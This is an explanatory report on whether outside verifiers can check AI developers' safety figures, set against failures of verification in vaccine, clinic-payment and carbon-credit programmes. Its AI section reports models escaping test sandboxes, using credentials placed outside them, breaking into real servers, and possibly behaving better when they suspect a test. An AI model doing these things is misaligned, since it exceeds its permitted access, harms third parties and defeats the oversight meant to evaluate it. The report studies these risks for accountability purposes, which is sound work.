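# Contracted verification of AI developers' reported safety metrics: independence, access and capacity

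## Who checks a developer's safety figures, and for whom

Companies that build advanced AI models publish figures on how those models behave in safety tests. Many appear in a system card, the report issued with a new model. Regulators, business customers, insurers, investors and the public may all act on these figures, yet the developer usually designs, runs and scores the tests and writes up the results. One remedy is contracted verification, in which an outside organisation, working under an agreement, checks whether a figure is accurate and whether it supports the developer's claim.

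A *reported safety metric* is any figure a developer states about the safety of a model or of the company itself. The *verifier* is the outside organisation that checks the figure, and the *relying party* is whoever acts on it once it has been checked.

### A figure from November 2026

Anthropic released its Claude Mythos 5.2 model in November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 9 November 2026). To produce one of the model's safety figures, Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, a closed computing environment that limits which files, tools and networks an AI agent can reach. It then ran the model through more than 1,800 scenarios, most of them solvable only by escaping, and counted how often the model used credentials or files placed outside the sandbox. The rate was 3.1%, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's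 *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

The 3.1% is about 56 scenarios out of 1,800. To rely on that figure, an outsider would need to know what Anthropic counted. Two weeks later, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) described an Anthropic test that is probably the source of the 3.1%, or closely related to it. Recent Claude models reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of Siren's scenarios. But Siren has three separate counts, as *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) explains: trying to reach what lies outside, using it, and using it without reasonable authority. The recent models scored between 0.6% and 1.6% on the last count. The 3.1% plausibly belongs to the middle one. The same runs can therefore produce an accurate headline figure of 30% or 1%, and readers will not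 always notice which count they are seeing. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) reported that the newer models fell for the trap 0.6% to 1.6% of the time, although it also quoted the much higher rate of reaching outside.

The count depends on the test conditions. Siren's models ran without the released products' safeguards, and some prompts stressed urgency or told the agent to search everywhere, according to Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*. When the researchers added six rules and a description of the sandbox to the model's instructions, the models reached outside the sandbox 68% to 96% less often. Such a rate therefore depends on both the model and its *harness*, the tools, instructions, memory and computing budget around it. A customer who deploys the model in a different harness should expect a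 different rate.

The models may also have behaved differently because they suspected a test. Clubic reports that the four most recent models raised the possibility of a test in their written reasoning in 43% to 67% of Siren scenarios, compared with 29% and 36% for the two older ones. The researchers do not know how much of the newer models' restraint comes from suspicion and how much from training. A model's recognition that it may be under test is called *evaluation awareness*. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) credits Anthropic with measuring how often Mythos 5.2 showed it, but objects that the system card hardly estimates how far it changed the model's behaviour.

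Three outside organisations, the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR, tested the underlying model before release, but that alone does not show whether the 3.1% is right. METR, for example, tested an early version that was stronger at AI research than the released model, as thezvi points out in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

### Developer, verifier and relying party

The developer knows nearly everything relevant: the runs it reported and any it dropped, the scoring rules, and how closely the training resembled the test. It wants to release its product and keep its methods secret. It also has reasons to want faults found early, since an agent that breaks into a stranger's server would hurt its business. Relying parties know only what the developer or the verifier publishes, and their needs differ. An insurer needs something like a probability of loss, which the 3.1% is not, while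 a customer wants to know what will happen in its own systems.

The verifier stands between the developer and the party relying on its safety figures, and knows what the developer chooses to show. It wants to be right, but it usually also wants the developer to invite it back. These aims conflict whenever the honest finding is unwelcome, especially when the developer pays the fee as well as granting access. The relying party values verification because it might reveal findings that embarrass the developer, even when the developer is the paying client.

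Evaluators that take no fee from developers still depend on them for access, which gives developers leverage. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, takes no payment from AI companies beyond free use of their products, yet it has disclosed that this free use and its work with unreleased models "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship," as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed to five business days with an OpenAI model and got four, although under the evaluators' own voluntary standard at least 20 are often necessary. Government bodies also depend on developers for access. In September 2026, Anthropic reportedly left the UK AI Security Institute out of pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*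 (Kelly, 2026) describes this as the first such omission for an Anthropic model.

Such checks can still be useful, and preparing for one can improve a developer's record before the outside review begins. In 2026 Anthropic engaged METR to investigate four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The agreement gave METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, and Anthropic said it intended to allow as much time as METR thought necessary. Anthropic's own first search had found only three of the incidents. The fourth came to light after staff assembling transcripts for METR noticed a set that the search had missed.

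### Verification, evaluation, audit and back-check

People use these words loosely, and a buyer who confuses them may pay for the wrong work. The table applies each to the 3.1%.

| Term | What the outside party does | What that would mean for the 3.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checks a claim that someone else has made | Recount the scenarios, read and re-run a sample, and ask whether the result supports the safety claim |
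| Evaluation | Measures the system afresh | Place Mythos 5.2 in newly designed sandboxes and report a new rate |
| Audit | Verifies claims and also judges systems and practices against a standard | Examine as well how Anthropic chose the test, who could change the scoring and how the result affected release |
| Back-check | Measures a sample of the verifier's own findings a second time, independently | Have another organisation re-score transcripts that the verifier has already passed |

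Audits also differ in depth, and a proposed four-step scale of AI Assurance Levels grades how much each lets outsiders conclude.

Buyers most easily confuse verification with evaluation, because both may involve running the model. Mythos 5, for example, used outside files or credentials in 39% of scenarios on Anthropic's sandbox test, and scored 25.8% on Siren's strictest count. When Anthropic rebuilt one of the real incidents as a simulated exercise, the model was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, with internet access on and cyber safeguards off, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs (21%). All four figures can be correct. A relying party that commissioned a new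 evaluation to confirm the 39% would get a fifth figure and still not know whether the 39% was sound.

Verification can confirm that a developer's figures are accurate without showing whether the developer ran the right tests. After the break-ins, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release auditing had given no warning of misalignment this severe. A verifier could have confirmed every figure from that auditing without discovering that the tests were the wrong ones.

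The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, makes nearly the same distinction in different terms in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). *Confirmatory* assessments examine how the developer did its own work and whether the conclusions follow, while *robustness* assessments test the same safety claims by different methods.

Confirmation can take several forms. In replication, the assessor re-runs the developer's tests, or more often only those behind results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. This can expose coding errors, biased scoring and sensitivity to small changes in a prompt. But it is expensive and requires a near-identical model and exact documentation, which the Forum admits are often hard to get. In a methodology review, the assessor examines whether the tests measure what they are supposed to, without running them. For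 the 3.1% figure, a reviewer might ask what scenarios built to be unsolvable from inside the sandbox can reveal about ordinary work. Such a review cannot catch errors that appear only when someone runs the test. In a holistic review, the assessor follows the argument from the evidence to the conclusion, here Anthropic's judgement that the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations is low. This depends heavily on the reviewer's skill, and the reviewer sees the documents rather than the system in operation.

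Robustness work includes open-ended assessment, in which outsiders choose their own methods, and adversarial testing, in which they try to defeat the safeguards as an attacker would. Agreement between different methods is stronger evidence than a repeat of one method, because a repeat inherits the flaws of the original design. But assessors vary in quality, and few people have both testing skill and knowledge of a field such as biology. The Forum also describes supplementation, in which outside experts extend the developer's own team, which may improve the tests but does not check them.

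The report describes practice from the developers' side. In its account, the developer decides when to bring assessors in and how deeply they look, and assessors receive "only the minimum information necessary". The report's terms are sound for a party relying on the safety figures, but that party can negotiate those defaults.

### The verifiers, and the demand for them in autumn 2026

Few organisations can check developers' safety figures. METR has its own task suites for measuring how far models can carry out AI research autonomously. Apollo Research specialises in detecting scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. Transluce is a research nonprofit whose head of governance, Conrad Stosz, chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. These organisations mostly publish evaluations, and experience with evaluation does not necessarily make them good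 at checking another team's figures.

Governments also test models. Besides the British institute's work, The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026) describes arrangements under which Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI give the US government access to new models for evaluation. Commercial firms are starting to do evaluations too. In mid-September 2026 Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose evaluators will work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's. Accenture also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to companies, and NPR found that neither firm's press release addressed the possible conflict of interest.

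Demand for outside checks rose after a summer of incidents. OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models, and Meta reported a testing incident. Anthropic and OpenAI then said they would expand their work with outside evaluators. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI in general.

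Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers: internal controls on the models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside examiner, and a board committee that receives everyone's reports. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the company is to work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". Either kind of examiner satisfies the accord, and both assess the controls, so a company could comply fully while its published safety figures went unchecked.

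The accord also doesn't guarantee that the relying party will see any audit results. It carries no penalties and no duty to publish those results, as PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* notes. Its operative verb is "should", and it has no legal weight, according to Eastland in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, though Trump called it "morally binding". Any enforceable duty has to come from elsewhere, such as California's laws. The signatories did allow for later legislation, saying "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", in the version quoted by Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

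### Programmes that pay for reported results

AI verification has a short record, but other fields have relied on hired verifiers for decades. The closest parallel is the *results-based programme*, which pays for verified results instead of for spending. A funder might pay a health service for each child vaccinated, or a buyer might pay a forestry project for each tonne of carbon it keeps out of the air. The organisation doing the work reports a number, an intermediary confirms it, and the funder or buyer then pays.

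The comparison is useful because the incentives are similar. The reporting party gains from a better number, and the party relying on that number cannot easily do the count itself, so it depends on an intermediary whose next contract may come from one of the two. The reward is less direct in AI. Anthropic is not paid for each escape avoided, but a good figure can make a release easier, reassure a customer or ease a regulator's concerns.

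The parallel is looser in other ways. A vaccination count records events that either happened or did not, whereas the 3.1% describes a model's behaviour in invented situations, and confirming it does not show what the model will do elsewhere. A health programme may also cover thousands of clinics, so a verifier can draw samples, compare clinics and keep working if it angers one of them. A verifier of frontier AI has only a handful of possible clients, and losing any of them would hurt it.

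The product also changes quickly. Mythos 5.2 was released about two months after the reports on Mythos 5.1's pre-release testing, and the sandbox figure fell from 21% to 3.1% between the two versions. A verifier who took the 20 business days in the evaluators' standard would have spent about half of those two months on a model that was about to be replaced.

The difference with the least precedent is that an AI model can respond to being tested. It may notice the inspection and behave better during it, even if nobody at the developer intends this, whereas vaccinated children play no part when clinic staff may tidy the register for an inspector. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where models believe nobody is watching. A verifier of AI figures therefore has to guard against both the reporting company, as verifiers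 elsewhere do, and the model.

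## How contracted verification failed in programmes that paid for reported results

Funders have paid for reported vaccinations, clinic services and carbon savings for more than two decades, and relied on verifiers to confirm the numbers. The verifiers often passed numbers that were far too high. Some had a commercial reason to pass them. Others recounted honestly but missed the error because the records they checked were wrong, and others found errors that nobody acted on. Large errors also got through in Gavi's vaccination programme and in Benin's clinics, where the funder's side hired the verifiers, so the independence that buyers tend to seek as a remedy was not enough there.

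### Gavi's payments per vaccinated child

Gavi is an international alliance that helps poorer countries buy and deliver vaccines. Its immunisation services support programme paid governments $20 for each additional child they reported as immunised with three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (DTP3). Clinic staff marked doses on tally sheets, and district offices passed the totals to the health ministry. The World Health Organization (WHO) and UNICEF reviewed the national figure and forwarded it to a committee that recommended the payment, according to Gavi's *Immunisation services support (ISS) update*.

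Gavi also hired outside auditors to test this paper trail. In a data quality audit, they visited a sample of clinics, recounted the doses in each clinic's own records and compared the recount with what the clinic had reported:

verification factor = (doses recounted in the records ÷ doses reported) × 100%

*Factors that affect immunization data quality in Kabarole District, Uganda* describes a 2016 audit of 49 health centres in western Uganda, which found a mean verification factor of 87%. A clinic has that factor if, for example, it reported 200 doses and can show records for 174. Thirteen centres had over-reported and two had under-reported. The causes were mostly ordinary ones such as arithmetic errors, missing tally sheets and, in some places, records that nobody could reach because the person in charge had left with the key.

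A lost record lowers the factor just as an invented dose should, so a factor of 87% does not mean that 13% of the doses were fictitious. A worse problem is that the audit can miss invented doses, because it only compares one piece of the clinic's paperwork with another. If a nurse marks a dose on the tally sheet that no child received, and then reports it, the auditor finds the mark and the clinic scores 100%. Many countries did badly even on this lenient test. *Assessment of immunization data quality of routine reports in Ho municipality* cites a study of 41 low-income countries in which almost half had a factor below 80%.

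Household surveys collect data from families instead of relying on clinic records. Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives*, used surveys to estimate DTP3 coverage in 193 countries from 1986 to 2006 and compared their estimates with the official ones. In the 51 countries that received Gavi's payments, governments had reported 13.9 million additional immunised children, but the survey-based estimate was 7.4 million, with an uncertainty range of 5.7 million to 9.2 million. At $20 a child, Gavi would have paid about $150 million based on the survey estimate, but it had paid $290 million.

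The overstatement varied widely between countries. Six reported about four times the increase that surveys supported, ten reported more than double, 23 reported less than double, and eight under-reported, according to the University of Washington's *Global childhood immunization coverage growing at only half the officially reported rate* (2008). In Niger and Mali, official coverage was almost 100%, while survey coverage was closer to 50%.

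There is good evidence that the payments contributed to the gap between official and survey figures. Lim and colleagues found that the gap grew significantly under Gavi's programme, after allowing for differences between countries and years. They also found large gaps during an earlier international immunisation campaign built around targets, so targets can probably inflate reports even without a payment per child. Stephen Lim said the team did not know the exact cause, and suggested poor record-keeping in clinics or pressure on health workers to meet their supervisors' targets.

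Gavi disputed the size of the overpayment. Its own analysis with WHO found possible overpayments of $30 million to $40 million in eight countries, of which about $33 million was for a single country that had so far received only half. Gavi objected that Lim and colleagues had included two countries that never received a reward, mixed start-up grants with reward payments, and relied on modelled values where survey data were missing. The first two objections, if right, lower the $140 million difference. But Gavi compared countries' reports with WHO and UNICEF coverage estimates, which Lim and colleagues had found also exceeded the survey results. The true overpayment was probably above Gavi's figure and below $140 million.

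Gavi had knowingly taken some of this risk. Its founders chose to rely on governments' data, despite known gaps between those data and household surveys, because they wanted to strengthen national systems rather than build parallel ones. An evaluation that Gavi commissioned in 2007 had also warned that some countries might misreport. After the study appeared, Gavi suspended the payments and awaited advice from a team of outside experts.

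The experts found no single "gold standard" for measuring results. They recommended calculating rewards from the WHO and UNICEF estimates and basing them partly on the proportion of children immunised, as well as the number. In March 2009 Gavi resumed payments to all but seven countries, according to Gavi's *Update immunisation services support (ISS)*. Its board accepted that the payments to those seven had followed the programme's rules, and it had found no misuse of funds, even though the programme had paid for more immunised children than the surveys indicated.

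The reported improvement was exaggerated but partly real. Using household surveys, *Has Gavi lived up to its promise?* estimates that Gavi's support raised DTP vaccination by about 8 percentage points in eligible countries, with an uncertainty range of 2 to 14 points. The data problem continued after 2009. *Root Causes of Poor Immunisation Data Quality and Proven Interventions* reports that official and survey coverage differed by more than 10% in 32 of 73 eligible countries between 2011 and 2015.

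### Clinics paid for each service

Performance-based financing applies the same idea to individual clinics. A clinic sends a monthly or quarterly invoice for the services it provided, a verifier checks the invoice, and the clinic receives a bonus it can divide between running costs and staff pay. In most schemes, interviewers also trace a sample of patients and ask whether they received the service, a check that Gavi's audits lacked.

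Benin began a results-based financing pilot in eight districts in 2012 with World Bank money. Antony, Bertone and Barthes describe it unusually frankly in *Exploring implementation practices in results-based financing* (2017). All three had worked for the agency that ran much of the verification and had reason to present that work favourably, so their criticisms are easier to believe.

The design had three layers of checks. The agency's staff visited each clinic every month and compared its invoice with its registers. Every quarter, district health officials scored the clinic against a quality checklist of about 100 items. For hospitals, colleagues from another district did the scoring, because some district officials worked in the local hospital and would have been scoring their own work. Community organisations were to trace patients each quarter and make unannounced visits to clinics.

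In the register checks, the average discrepancy between what clinics declared and what the agency could verify ranged from 4% for new users of family planning to 51% for patients referred to hospital, and it stayed roughly stable over time for each service. In the first round of patient tracing, in 2013, interviewers failed to find between 12% and 47% of the patients. Some of those patients may never have existed, while others may have moved or lived too far away for interviewers with little money for travel to reach.

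These findings had few consequences. Officials preferred dialogue to fines, even where clinics had over-reported, and they applied no sanctions for the frauds that patient tracing detected. Nobody analysed the patient satisfaction data, and the unannounced visits never took place. Antony and colleagues conclude that this reluctance to impose sanctions made the verification, and the money and time spent on it, practically irrelevant. That is slightly overstated, since the register checks still determined the size of each clinic's bonus. But a clinic that inflated its invoice risked losing only the excess, so it still had a financial incentive to inflate.

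The contracts for tracing patients also weakened it as a check. The community organisations received a fixed sum however many patients they traced, and paid their interviewers too little to cover the interviewers' costs. The agency was supposed to supervise the organisations, but their contracts did not make them accountable to it, so it struggled to enforce deadlines or reporting standards. The organisations were mostly national charities headquartered in the country's largest city, and their ties to the communities whose views they were meant to collect were uncertain.

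Between July 2013 and June 2014, verification cost about $958,000, or about 50 cents for each dollar of the roughly $1.94 million paid to clinics in bonuses. The community organisations received 61% of the verification money, although officials used their data least. The agency's field staff spent 67% of their time on verification and complained that it crowded out the coaching and feedback they thought more useful. Clinics waited up to eight months between providing a service and receiving the bonus, which weakened the link between effort and reward that the scheme depended on.

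The 50-cent figure comes from a pilot that Benin ran as a randomised trial. The agency verified clinics in both arms, although only one arm earned bonuses for performance, so a scheme without the trial would have had fewer clinics to check for the same bonuses. But the figure leaves out the time that officials and agency staff spent on the work. In Burundi, verification accounted for 16% of the total cost of the national scheme, compared with 25–30% of the budget in its pilot, according to research that Antony and colleagues cite. Sanctions were rare in Burundi too.

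A programme in Zimbabwe gives better evidence on what register checks miss. With support from the Gates Foundation, the health charity Population Services International (PSI) expanded voluntary male circumcision, which lowers the risk of HIV infection. The programme paid PSI and its staff per procedure, and paid PSI and its recruiters more when the patient was aged 15 to 29. Interviewers then asked a sample of patients whether they had been circumcised, roughly when, in which district and by which method. A record failed if any answer did not plausibly match it.

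In *Factors associated with overreporting based on community verification results*, Gorman, Arce and colleagues (2025) analysed 2,565 of these sampled records, all judged sufficiently complete on paper. Interviewers failed to reach 45% of the patients. Of the 1,412 they did reach, 19% could not plausibly confirm the procedure. The true share of unsupported records could therefore be anywhere from 10%, if all the unreached patients were genuine, to 55%, if none were. The 19% is usually quoted alone, which hides most of this uncertainty.

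Compared with boys under 15, patients in the age group that attracted higher payments had about 2.9 times the odds of not being interviewed and about 2.2 times the odds of not confirming the procedure. Verifiers suspected that staff had completed records for men who signed up with a recruiter but never had the operation. Gorman and colleagues treat this as a sign of possible fabrication, but note that older patients may instead have given false details to avoid follow-up. In-person interviews found more unconfirmed procedures than phone interviews, so the cheaper phone method probably missed some.

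Another weakness was that PSI, which earned money for each procedure, drew the sample itself. It selected the records for checking and then picked patients at random from them, but it chose the months and left out locations with 50 or fewer reported procedures. Gorman and colleagues report no manipulation of the sample, but a funder could not easily rule it out.

Despite results like these, funders often make little use of what patients tell them. Gorman and colleagues found eight earlier case studies of schemes that interviewed patients, and in five of them the researchers had noted this problem. Funders usually base payment on the clinics' own registers, which are cheaper to check.

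British aid extended payment by results to education and water. The Girls' Education Challenge tied part of some projects' funding to how much girls' test scores rose relative to a comparison group. The projects hired the evaluators who measured these gains, so each evaluator was in effect deciding how much its client would earn. A project could also teach well and still lose money if the comparison schools improved too. In water and sanitation, the WASH Results Programme paid suppliers only after a verifier had confirmed their results, so suppliers had to finance the work and the evidence for it until then.

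### Carbon credits and their auditors

Carbon credits are awarded for the difference between actual emissions and what emissions would have been without the project. Unlike the results that clinics report, this difference depends on a quantity that nobody can observe. A saving that would not have occurred without the credits is *additional*, and most disputes over carbon credits are about whether the savings were additional.

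The first large test came under the United Nations' Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), which let projects in developing countries sell credits to help richer countries meet their climate targets. Accredited private firms validated a project's plan before the UN registered it and later verified the emission reductions it reported. Two firms dominated this work. The Norwegian company DNV had validated close to half of all registered projects, according to SWZ Maritime's *DNV's CDM accreditation reinstated* (2009), and the Swiss group SGS had verified almost half of the registered reductions, according to Recharge's *SGS hopes to make quick return to CDM market* (2009).

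The scheme's Executive Board suspended both within a year. The CDM Executive Board's *List of non-conformities of DNV* sets out five failures that inspectors reported after visiting DNV's Oslo office in November 2008. Among them, DNV had not analysed what technical expertise its work required or followed its plan for internal audits. In a sample of five projects, the inspectors found no evidence that the named technical expert had contributed to the validation work, and in one verification the person who approved the result was not qualified to do so. DNV replied that the standards were unclear on some of these points and that its procedures did not require some of the missing paperwork. Down To Earth's *UN suspended project verifier* put the value of the market at $13 billion.

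SGS's British subsidiary followed in September 2009. The Board had noticed that a request about one project contradicted information in earlier requests, and SGS's own reviewers had missed the inconsistency. Inspectors then found six failures, listed in the CDM Executive Board's *SGS United Kingdom Ltd. Details of non-conformities and identified corrective actions*. SGS had approved staff as experts largely because they had taken part in previous audits, although the rules required working experience. Its second reviewers also failed to catch what the first teams had left out.

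Neither suspension lasted long. DNV was back by February 2009, and IISD (2009), the news service of a sustainable development institute, reported that the Board readmitted SGS at a meeting that ended on 4 December. While suspended, DNV continued work on its existing projects but could not submit them for registration or request credits. In 2010 the Board acted against two more firms, TÜV SÜD and KEMCO, partly over the qualifications of their staff. An analyst quoted in Eco-Business' *U.N. panel suspends two more carbon emissions auditors* expected no immediate effect on prices, because the UN had such a backlog of credits that others would take TÜV SÜD's place in the queue.

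The Board was inspecting the firms' staffing and procedures, and it did not find that the credits were wrong. In SGS's case, it said it did not think the inconsistency had affected the number of credits already issued. *How additional is the Clean Development Mechanism?* (Cames, Harthan and colleagues, 2016), a later study for the European Commission, examined whether the projects had needed the credits at all, which the inspectors had not done. About eight in ten of the projects certified for 2012 to 2020, especially wind and hydroelectric plants, would probably have gone ahead anyway, according to the summary in *Clean Development Mechanism* by INFRAS, one of the institutes behind the study. Critics disputed the study (Carbon Mechanisms, *CDM critique*). If it is even roughly right, a fully staffed DNV with perfect files would still have approved many worthless credits, because the rules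 required it to accept them.

*Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* combines 14 studies of 2,346 carbon projects with 51 studies of similar projects that earned no credits. It covers about a fifth of all credits issued and estimates that less than 16% of the credits from the projects it examined represented real emission reductions.

| Type of project | Share of credits that were real reductions |
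|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23, an industrial waste gas | 68% |
| Avoiding deforestation | 25% |
| Destroying SF6, another industrial gas | 16% |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% |
| Wind power | No statistically significant reduction |
| Improved forest management | No statistically significant reduction |

Factories can meter both industrial gases, but the share of reductions that were real was four times as high for one as for the other. Exact measurement of what a project does is evidently not enough if the assumption about what would have happened without the project is wrong.

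Forest projects show where that assumption fails. *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* combines six independent evaluations of 44 projects. Most of the projects reduced deforestation, but together they claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations justified. The difference arose because the projects chose comparison areas and modelled future clearance in ways that made their results look good. The choice of forest-cover data did not drive it, so an auditor who re-measured the forest would have found the data in order.

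#### Giles and Coglianese's case against the auditors

Most of today's voluntary carbon market runs through private registries, the largest of which is Verra. These registries set the rules, approve auditors and issue credits, but each project's developer chooses and pays its own auditor. Cynthia Giles, who formerly ran enforcement at the US Environmental Protection Agency, and Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, argue in *Auditors can't save carbon offsets* (2025) that this arrangement cannot guarantee that credits are real.

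They argue that auditors compete for developers' business and know they are unlikely to be rehired if they reject many credits. If four in five credits are unsound, as some research suggests, an honest auditor would have to reject most of what its clients submit. Giles thinks no auditing company could survive doing that, however closely a registry supervised it.

They also claim that people unconsciously read evidence in favour of whoever they work for. In laboratory studies this happens even when the client is imaginary and no money changes hands. In the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *The Conflicted Role of Auditors in Carbon Markets*, Giles describes an experiment in which financial auditors had to explain their reasoning to a panel, which was meant to make them more careful but made the bias worse.

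Carbon auditing leaves a lot of scope for this bias because so much of it depends on judgement. Giles counted more than 100 judgements in a single audit, according to Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025). Nobody in the market challenges high estimates, because they give developers more credits to sell, registries more fees, and buyers more credits for their money. Unlike an insurer, which has a reason to dispute an inflated hospital bill, a company buying credits to offset its emissions may be content with an exaggerated claim.

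Giles and Coglianese tested whether a few bad auditors were responsible by examining 95 Verra projects that registries or peer-reviewed research had already identified as seriously overstated. These projects had gone through 305 audits, and 21 of the 33 auditors that Verra approved at the time had carried out at least one. Four auditors had signed off on the Kariba forest project in Zimbabwe, which received up to 30 times as many credits as it should have, and Giles says that all four are still auditing.

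Verra's reply, in *Beyond the Headlines*, is partly persuasive. Verra points out that the 95 projects make up less than 4% of those it has validated, and that some involved alleged fraud by the developers, which an auditor may be unable to detect. It says that four auditors carried out most of the problematic validations. Verra also suspended four auditors over 37 rice-growing projects. On the conflict of interest, it notes that the party seeking certification pays in most industries, and asks who else would.

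Giles and Coglianese never claimed that the 95 projects were typical, and they repeat this in replies that REDD-Monitor reprints in *Caveat emptor*. The figure of 21 in 33 does not establish that auditors perform badly in general. The 305 audits average more than nine per approved auditor, so most busy firms would have approved at least one bad project even if each made mistakes only rarely. To judge their general performance, one would need to know how many sound projects the same firms had approved and how many unsound ones they had turned away. Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025) cites the same result, as 64% of active auditors, when it alleges "extensive audit failure". The figure does show that the problem extends well beyond one or two firms, but not that the method of payment caused it. A randomised experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state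 of Gujarat is better evidence on that question.

The auditors' trade association answered that auditors check whether a project follows the registry's rules, and that the registry is responsible for the credits it issues. Verra likewise says that an auditor's job is to apply the rules, although it has also told buyers that auditors ensure a project's climate impact is real. If the association is right about the auditor's job, many of these audits may have been done properly. But buyers who took them as proof of a real emissions saving were relying on a check that nobody had carried out.

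### Five kinds of failure

These cases sort into five kinds of failure. The right-hand column gives a remedy that sounds sensible and would have done little.

| Failure | Clearest example | Remedy that would have done little |
|---|---|---|
| False confirmation because of incentives | Auditors whom developers choose and pay approve overstated carbon projects | Making auditors explain their reasoning |
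| Shallow checking for want of capacity | SGS approves staff as experts without the required working experience | Changing who pays the firm |
| Faithful checking of an invalid measure | Auditors match a clinic's report to tally sheets that may be false | A more careful recount |
| Errors found without consequence | Benin's officials see over-reporting and impose no sanctions | More checks |
| Checking that costs more than it protects | Benin spends about 50 cents on verification per dollar of bonus | A larger sample |

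The evidence behind the rows is uneven. Invalid measures are the best documented, because researchers could compare official vaccination counts with household surveys, and claimed forest savings with independent estimates. Benin's own records establish the lack of consequences. The evidence on incentives within these programmes is circumstantial. The clustering of doubtful records among Zimbabwe's better-paid patients is suggestive, but it is evidence about the people reporting results, not about whether a verifier distorted a finding. The case against carbon auditors relies on experiments from other settings.

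Most real programmes combine several failures, and fixing one can expose another. If a registry chose the auditors instead of developers, auditors could reject weak assumptions without losing clients, which would help wherever the rules leave room for judgement. But they would still have to approve a project that satisfied the rules, even if its comparison area made its results look better than they were. The forest synthesis similarly calls recent reforms, which give assessment to parties without a conflict of interest and restrict developers' choice of methods, critical but insufficient. It recommends certifying savings afterwards, against a credible estimate of what would have happened without the project.

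### What verification prevented, and at what price

The strongest evidence that verification helps comes from Zimbabwe. Each district was checked in two rounds, and the odds that a patient could not confirm the procedure were about 60% lower in the second. Gorman and colleagues kept only the first check at each location, so the fall cannot come simply from staff tidying up the same records. Staff had probably heard about the earlier round, or been through it elsewhere, and become more careful or more honest. The comparison was not randomised, and in one version of the analysis second-round patients were harder to reach, which may have hidden some bad records. Even so, other research that Gorman and colleagues cite also finds that audits improve data.

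Gavi's case offers weaker support. After the dispute over its payments, Gavi identified 12 countries with discrepancies and later took five off the list because they had significantly improved their data systems. In Benin, average quality scores at health centres rose from 39% to 71% between early 2012 and late 2015. Bonuses and coaching came with the inspections, so no one can say how much of the rise was due to verification, or how much was due to clinics learning what was on the checklist.

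Argentina's Plan Nacer, one of the largest health programmes of this type, may be another success. *Verification of Performance in Results-Based Financing Programs* uses it to study how verification works. The study treats verification as crucial to maintaining trust in such schemes, but describes information about its effectiveness and cost as scarce. A World Bank comparison of several programmes by Vergeer, Heard and colleagues, *Verification in results-based financing for health*, also found little evidence on how the choice of verification strategy affects the results.

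The effect of verification is hard to measure, partly because deterred errors never appear in the records. If a verifier finds errors in 2% of records, the clinics may be honest or afraid of the verifier, or the verifier may be missing most of the errors. To tell which, a programme would have to leave some randomly chosen clinics unchecked and then, without warning them in advance, count their services by an independent method. Benin's trial could not do this because the agency verified both arms. Few funders would agree to pay invoices they had deliberately left unchecked.

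Benin spent 50 cents on verification for every dollar of bonus, so its checks saved money only if clinics would otherwise have claimed at least $1.50 for every dollar they had earned. How much they would have claimed is unknown. The discrepancies that verifiers caught ranged from 4% to 51% depending on the service, so catching them probably did not cover the cost. The checks may still have covered their cost if they also deterred a great deal of fabrication. A funder may also reasonably value verification for other benefits, such as reliable health data and public confidence in the scheme.

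Whether verification would have saved Gavi money depends on which estimate of the overpayment one accepts. If Gavi had spent 16% of its $290 million, the same share as Burundi, on surveys good enough to prevent overpayment, they would have cost about $46 million. That is far less than the $140 million overpayment implied by Lim and colleagues' figures, but more than Gavi's own estimate of $30 million to $40 million. Programmes can reduce the cost by concentrating checks where errors are most likely, as Gorman and colleagues propose, but they first need some reliable measurements to identify those places. Benin instead suspended its patient interviews because they were expensive and officials made little use of the results. Until a replacement was ready, the scheme could use only a clinic's own registers to confirm that the clinic had delivered the services it billed for.

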